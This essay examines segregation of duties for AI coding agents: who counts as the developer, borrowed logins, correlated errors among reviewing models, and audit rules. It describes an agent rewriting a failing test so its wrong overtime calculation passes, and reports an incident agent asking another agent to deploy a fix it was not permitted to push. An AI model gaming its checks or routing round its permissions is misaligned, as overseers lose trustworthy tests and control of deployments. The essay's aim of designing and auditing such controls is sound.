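In the example above, suppose the model flags 100 of the 200 weekly changes, including 83% of the faulty ones. The reviewer now has time to read every flagged change properly, and failures fall from three a week to about 2.3. The agents can release the other 100 changes without waiting. An automated release could also avoid a slip like Knight Capital's.

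### What data would decide it

Companies mostly need to know how many production failures a human approval prevents and how much delay it causes. Counts of reverts and later fixes are only indirect evidence of this.

A company could find out by taking agents' changes that it considers low-risk and choosing at random which ones need a person's approval before release. For each change, it would record how long any approval took, whether the change caused a failure, and what the failure cost. It would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 1%. At 200 changes a week in total, that would take about 23 weeks.

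An experiment of that size couldn't measure how often agents delete live databases, because such accidents are presumably much rarer. Companies would have to pool their records, including how many agents had production access and never damaged anything. Until someone publishes such figures, it is safer to keep production logins and tokens away from agents, which can usually write and test code without them.

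## Who is the developer when an agent writes and deploys code?

A company can keep production logins away from agents only if it knows which logins the agents use. Often an agent has no login of its own and runs under the account of the engineer who started it.

Suppose Anna, the furniture maker's developer, asks a coding agent to fix how the billing program handles returns. Working under her account, the agent edits the code, approves the change and starts the deployment. The log shows Anna doing all three. The people who wrote the separation rule were thinking of employees with job titles, so the company first has to decide who the developer was.

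### Three readings of the rule

Perhaps the agent was the developer. GAO defines a programmer by the work, and the agent did most of it. Anna may not have read any of the code, so she can review it without the author's assumptions, as a reviewer should. If so, the agent must not promote the change, but Anna may approve and promote it.

Another possible answer is that the agent was a tool and Anna was the developer. Nobody calls a compiler a developer, although it produces the instructions that the computer runs. Anna chose the task and told the agent what to do, and the company can dismiss her if she was careless or dishonest. If she asked for a change that benefits her, her own approval is not an independent check, so she needs a colleague to approve it, just as if she had typed the code herself.

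The company could also attach the duties to accounts, regardless of who or what is using them. Under this reading, no account that can change a program may also approve or deploy the change. A computer can enforce this because it can check an account's permissions even when it can't detect whether Anna or an agent is using it. Auditors already do something similar when they compare the list of developers with the accounts that can change production. The company also wouldn't have to rewrite its policy whenever a new kind of tool appeared.

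All three readings forbid what happened at the furniture maker, but they lead to different repairs:

| Reading | Who broke the rule | Simplest repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is the developer | The agent | Anna approves and deploys the change | Anna asked for something dishonest |
| The agent is a tool | Anna | Her colleague Ben approves the change and a release operator deploys it | Ben has too many changes to read |
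| Duties belong to accounts | Whoever gave one account all three permissions | Three accounts with one permission each | Anna, or one model, is behind all three accounts |

Whether the agent counts as the developer or as a tool affects ordinary work. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from the accounting and auditing organizations that wrote the common definition of internal control, gives the example of a programmer who uses AI to write code and then reviews it. If the agent is the developer, the code has been reviewed by someone else, but if the agent is a tool, the programmer is checking her own work. KPMG's *From Theory to Practice* (2026), a set of slides on Sarbanes-Oxley, states firmly that people who review their own work don't provide a control, though it is discussing business processes, not agents.

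Anna's review helps guard against honest mistakes if she reads the code. Treating the agent as her tool is the safer way to prevent fraud, because the rule then applies to her too.

### What a borrowed login hides

An agent that uses Anna's account gets permissions it doesn't need to handle returned goods, and her approval no longer shows that she looked at anything.

KPMG describes a similar problem with directories of user accounts. If the directory misidentifies a user, the accounting system applies its rules to the wrong person, so its controls are useless even if they work as designed. KPMG's example is an administrator who gives himself the finance director's permissions. An agent that approves a change as Anna has the same effect without anyone tampering with the directory.

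Security specialists quoted by TechInformed want agents to have their own identities. Daniela Giannini of Black Duck wants each agent to act "on behalf of" a verified user. David Girvin of Sumo Logic would keep an agent out of a company's work unless the company can say what the agent did, with which credential and why. Both work for security vendors, but their advice is sensible. If the furniture maker followed it, the log would show that a billing agent changed a certain file at 10:14, that Anna had started the agent, and which request it was working on. The agent would have only the permissions for that task, and the auditor would still have a person to question.

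Separate credentials can leak, however. According to TechInformed, GitGuardian, another security vendor, found passwords or similar secrets in 3.2% of public code changes made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. GitGuardian cautioned that the agent isn't solely responsible, because people accept and publish this code. If the leaked secret is a deployment token, whoever finds it can act as the agent. A token that expires when the task ends limits this risk.

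Someone also has to answer for what the agent does. COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. Naming an owner tells the auditor whom to contact, but it doesn't show that the owner understood any particular change.

### Why two agents aren't two people

The furniture maker could give one agent an account for writing code and another an account for approving it, so that each account had a single duty. But the separation rule assumes that the second person is independent, with his own judgment and interests.

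Suppose one reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faults. If a second reviewer also misses 20 in 100, independently of the first, only four get past both. If the second misses the same faults as the first, all 20 get past, even though the company has two approvals on file in either case.

Two agents with separate accounts can still share several things:

- **The model.** If it tends to misunderstand refunds, the reviewing agent may accept the mistake that the writing agent made.
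- **Instructions.** If a shared file gives the wrong deadline for returns, both agents will apply it, even if they run on different models.
- **Context.** The reviewer may read the writer's explanation of the change and accept its assumptions along with it.
- **The operator.** If Anna directs both agents, she can tell one to write a dishonest change and the other to approve it.

A different model helps only with the first of these. Anna's control over both agents is an organizational problem, which the company has to solve by putting somebody else in charge of the reviewer.

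### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defense program without communicating, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They produced 69 versions using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, then ran the 48 that passed an initial test on a million random cases.

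Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the agent system often made no difference. In 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems in which both versions failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. A reviewing agent that makes the same mistake would approve the code.

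Using several versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad version. Excluding that version, the single-version average would have been about 173.

Other research also finds that using different models helps, but less than it would if the models failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. Voting among three or five solutions achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the solutions came from one model.

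Both experiments compared programs that agents wrote, while Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers directly. The study planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4, from a different company, found 56.7%. This is the closest evidence to the furniture maker's case, but it comes from one small study. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 also did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Starting a fresh session made no significant difference to Claude's score, so clearing the context may not make a reviewer much more independent.

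Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. These were older models, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern, with failing models choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Adding reviewers doesn't help if the one that spots the error is outvoted.

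Few studies compare this with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures come from forecasting rather than code review, so they only weakly suggest that two people reviewing code would differ more than two models would.

A more popular worry is that a model will favor its own work, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four models corrections to their own drafts, after a separate program had verified the corrections. The models rejected these corrections no more often than models that hadn't written the drafts. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku seemed to prefer its own code to DeepSeek's, but the preference disappeared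 once the researchers standardized the code's style. An impartial reviewing agent can therefore still miss the fault, because it wouldn't have noticed it in anyone's code.

A second agent is still worth using, since it catches some faults and costs little. But the furniture maker shouldn't count it as a second person without testing it. One test would be to plant known faults in copies of real changes and record how many get past both agents.

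### When the agent can edit its own tests

Clark and Wilson's model distinguishes the person who certifies a program from the person who runs it. In an automated pipeline, the tests and deployment settings handle much of the certification, because they determine whether a change may go live. An agent that starts the deployment is the executor, and if it can also edit the tests, it is the certifier as well.

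In the payroll correction, an existing test expects $75 of overtime pay, but the agent's code produces $60, so the test fails. The agent concludes that the test is out of date, changes the expected figure to $60 and runs it again. The tests now pass, and the pipeline installs the wrong calculation. The agent could get the same result by changing a setting so that failed tests no longer block a release.

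This can happen without bad intent, since tests do go out of date. But the company can no longer learn anything about the code from the passing test.

Giving the deployment to another account would satisfy Clark and Wilson but leave the agent free to certify its own code. The company has to keep the author away from certification as well. In practice, it could do this:

1. The pipeline runs the tests from the last approved version, along with any new ones that the agent adds.
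2. If an existing test needs changing, someone who knows the overtime policy approves the new expected result.
3. The coding agent can read the deployment settings, the list of approvers and the reviewing agent's instructions, but can't change them.

The instructions belong on that list because an agent that can edit them can tell its reviewer what to ignore. COSO similarly advises companies to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output.

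Auditors have to check these settings too. KPMG describes an inspection that faulted an insurance company's auditors for testing a manual procedure for separating duties. The company enforced the separation through workflow settings in Azure DevOps, a tool for managing and releasing code, and the auditors never checked who could approve what in the tool.

### What Anthropic says it does

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, reports that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Several agents, each with a narrow task, review every proposed change. Changes to some codebases always need a person's approval. In other codebases, agents can approve changes, and people review a sample weighted toward the riskier ones.

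Clinton says human accountability remains central, but this evidently doesn't mean a person reads every change. For less critical code, Anthropic has replaced a preventive control with a partly detective one, as small companies without enough staff have long done.

New reviewing agents start on probation, during which they only post comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. This is a good way to find out what a reviewer misses, but Clinton doesn't publish the results. He reports that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. Neither figure measures how many faults now get through.

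He also claims that the specialized reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no evidence. Narrow tasks probably help, since an agent looking for security holes will find different problems from one checking calculations. But if the reviewers all run on Claude, as they appear to, the research on shared errors suggests they will share some blind spots. Anthropic also sells coding agents, so it has an interest in making automated review look reliable.

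Clinton's most useful example is a failure involving an Anthropic agent that investigates incidents. The agent could read production logs, write documents and post messages, but not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review step stopped this. Clinton concluded that people setting an agent's limits have to consider the other agents it can reach.

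The two agents had separate accounts with different permissions, and checking either account alone would have found nothing wrong. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) make the same argument in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, written for the accounting firm PwC. In their scenario, which seems to be illustrative, agents in four business systems each do something permitted, and together they pay commissions larger than the profit on 87 deals. They advise companies to assess segregation of duties across the whole chain of agents. For the furniture maker, that means checking what the billing agent could get done by sending requests to every other agent it can message.

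### What is binding and what is advice

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to US public companies, and the PCAOB's standards apply to their auditors. Neither Section 404 nor AS 2201, the PCAOB's main standard on internal control, addresses whether an agent is a developer. According to KPMG, auditing standards require enough good evidence that the relevant controls work, but do not require all code to be documented and explained.

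COSO's guidance on AI is advice. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) lists it as applicable to all entities, which means it is intended for all of them, not that they must follow it. Lamb's *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (2026) calls it a practical roadmap in the magazine of the Institute of Internal Auditors, one of COSO's five sponsors. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends matching the amount of human review and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. The PwC article is also advice, from a firm that sells such services.

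COSO comes closest to accepting a machine as the second party. It says automated release processes should include independent validation, "human or automated", when a company changes its AI systems. That passage is about changes such as a new model or prompt, so it doesn't directly cover a billing program that an agent edited. COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, but doesn't say how a company would establish that they are independent.

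ISACA's 2012 article on segregation of duties predates coding agents, but its objection to programmers reviewing their own code applies equally to agents. Regulators may have written more specific rules for some industries, so a bank, for example, should check those before relying on COSO.

Without a specific rule, the furniture maker's auditor would probably assess the agent's access as he would assess Anna's. If the company relies on a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes, he should ask for evidence that the second agent catches them.
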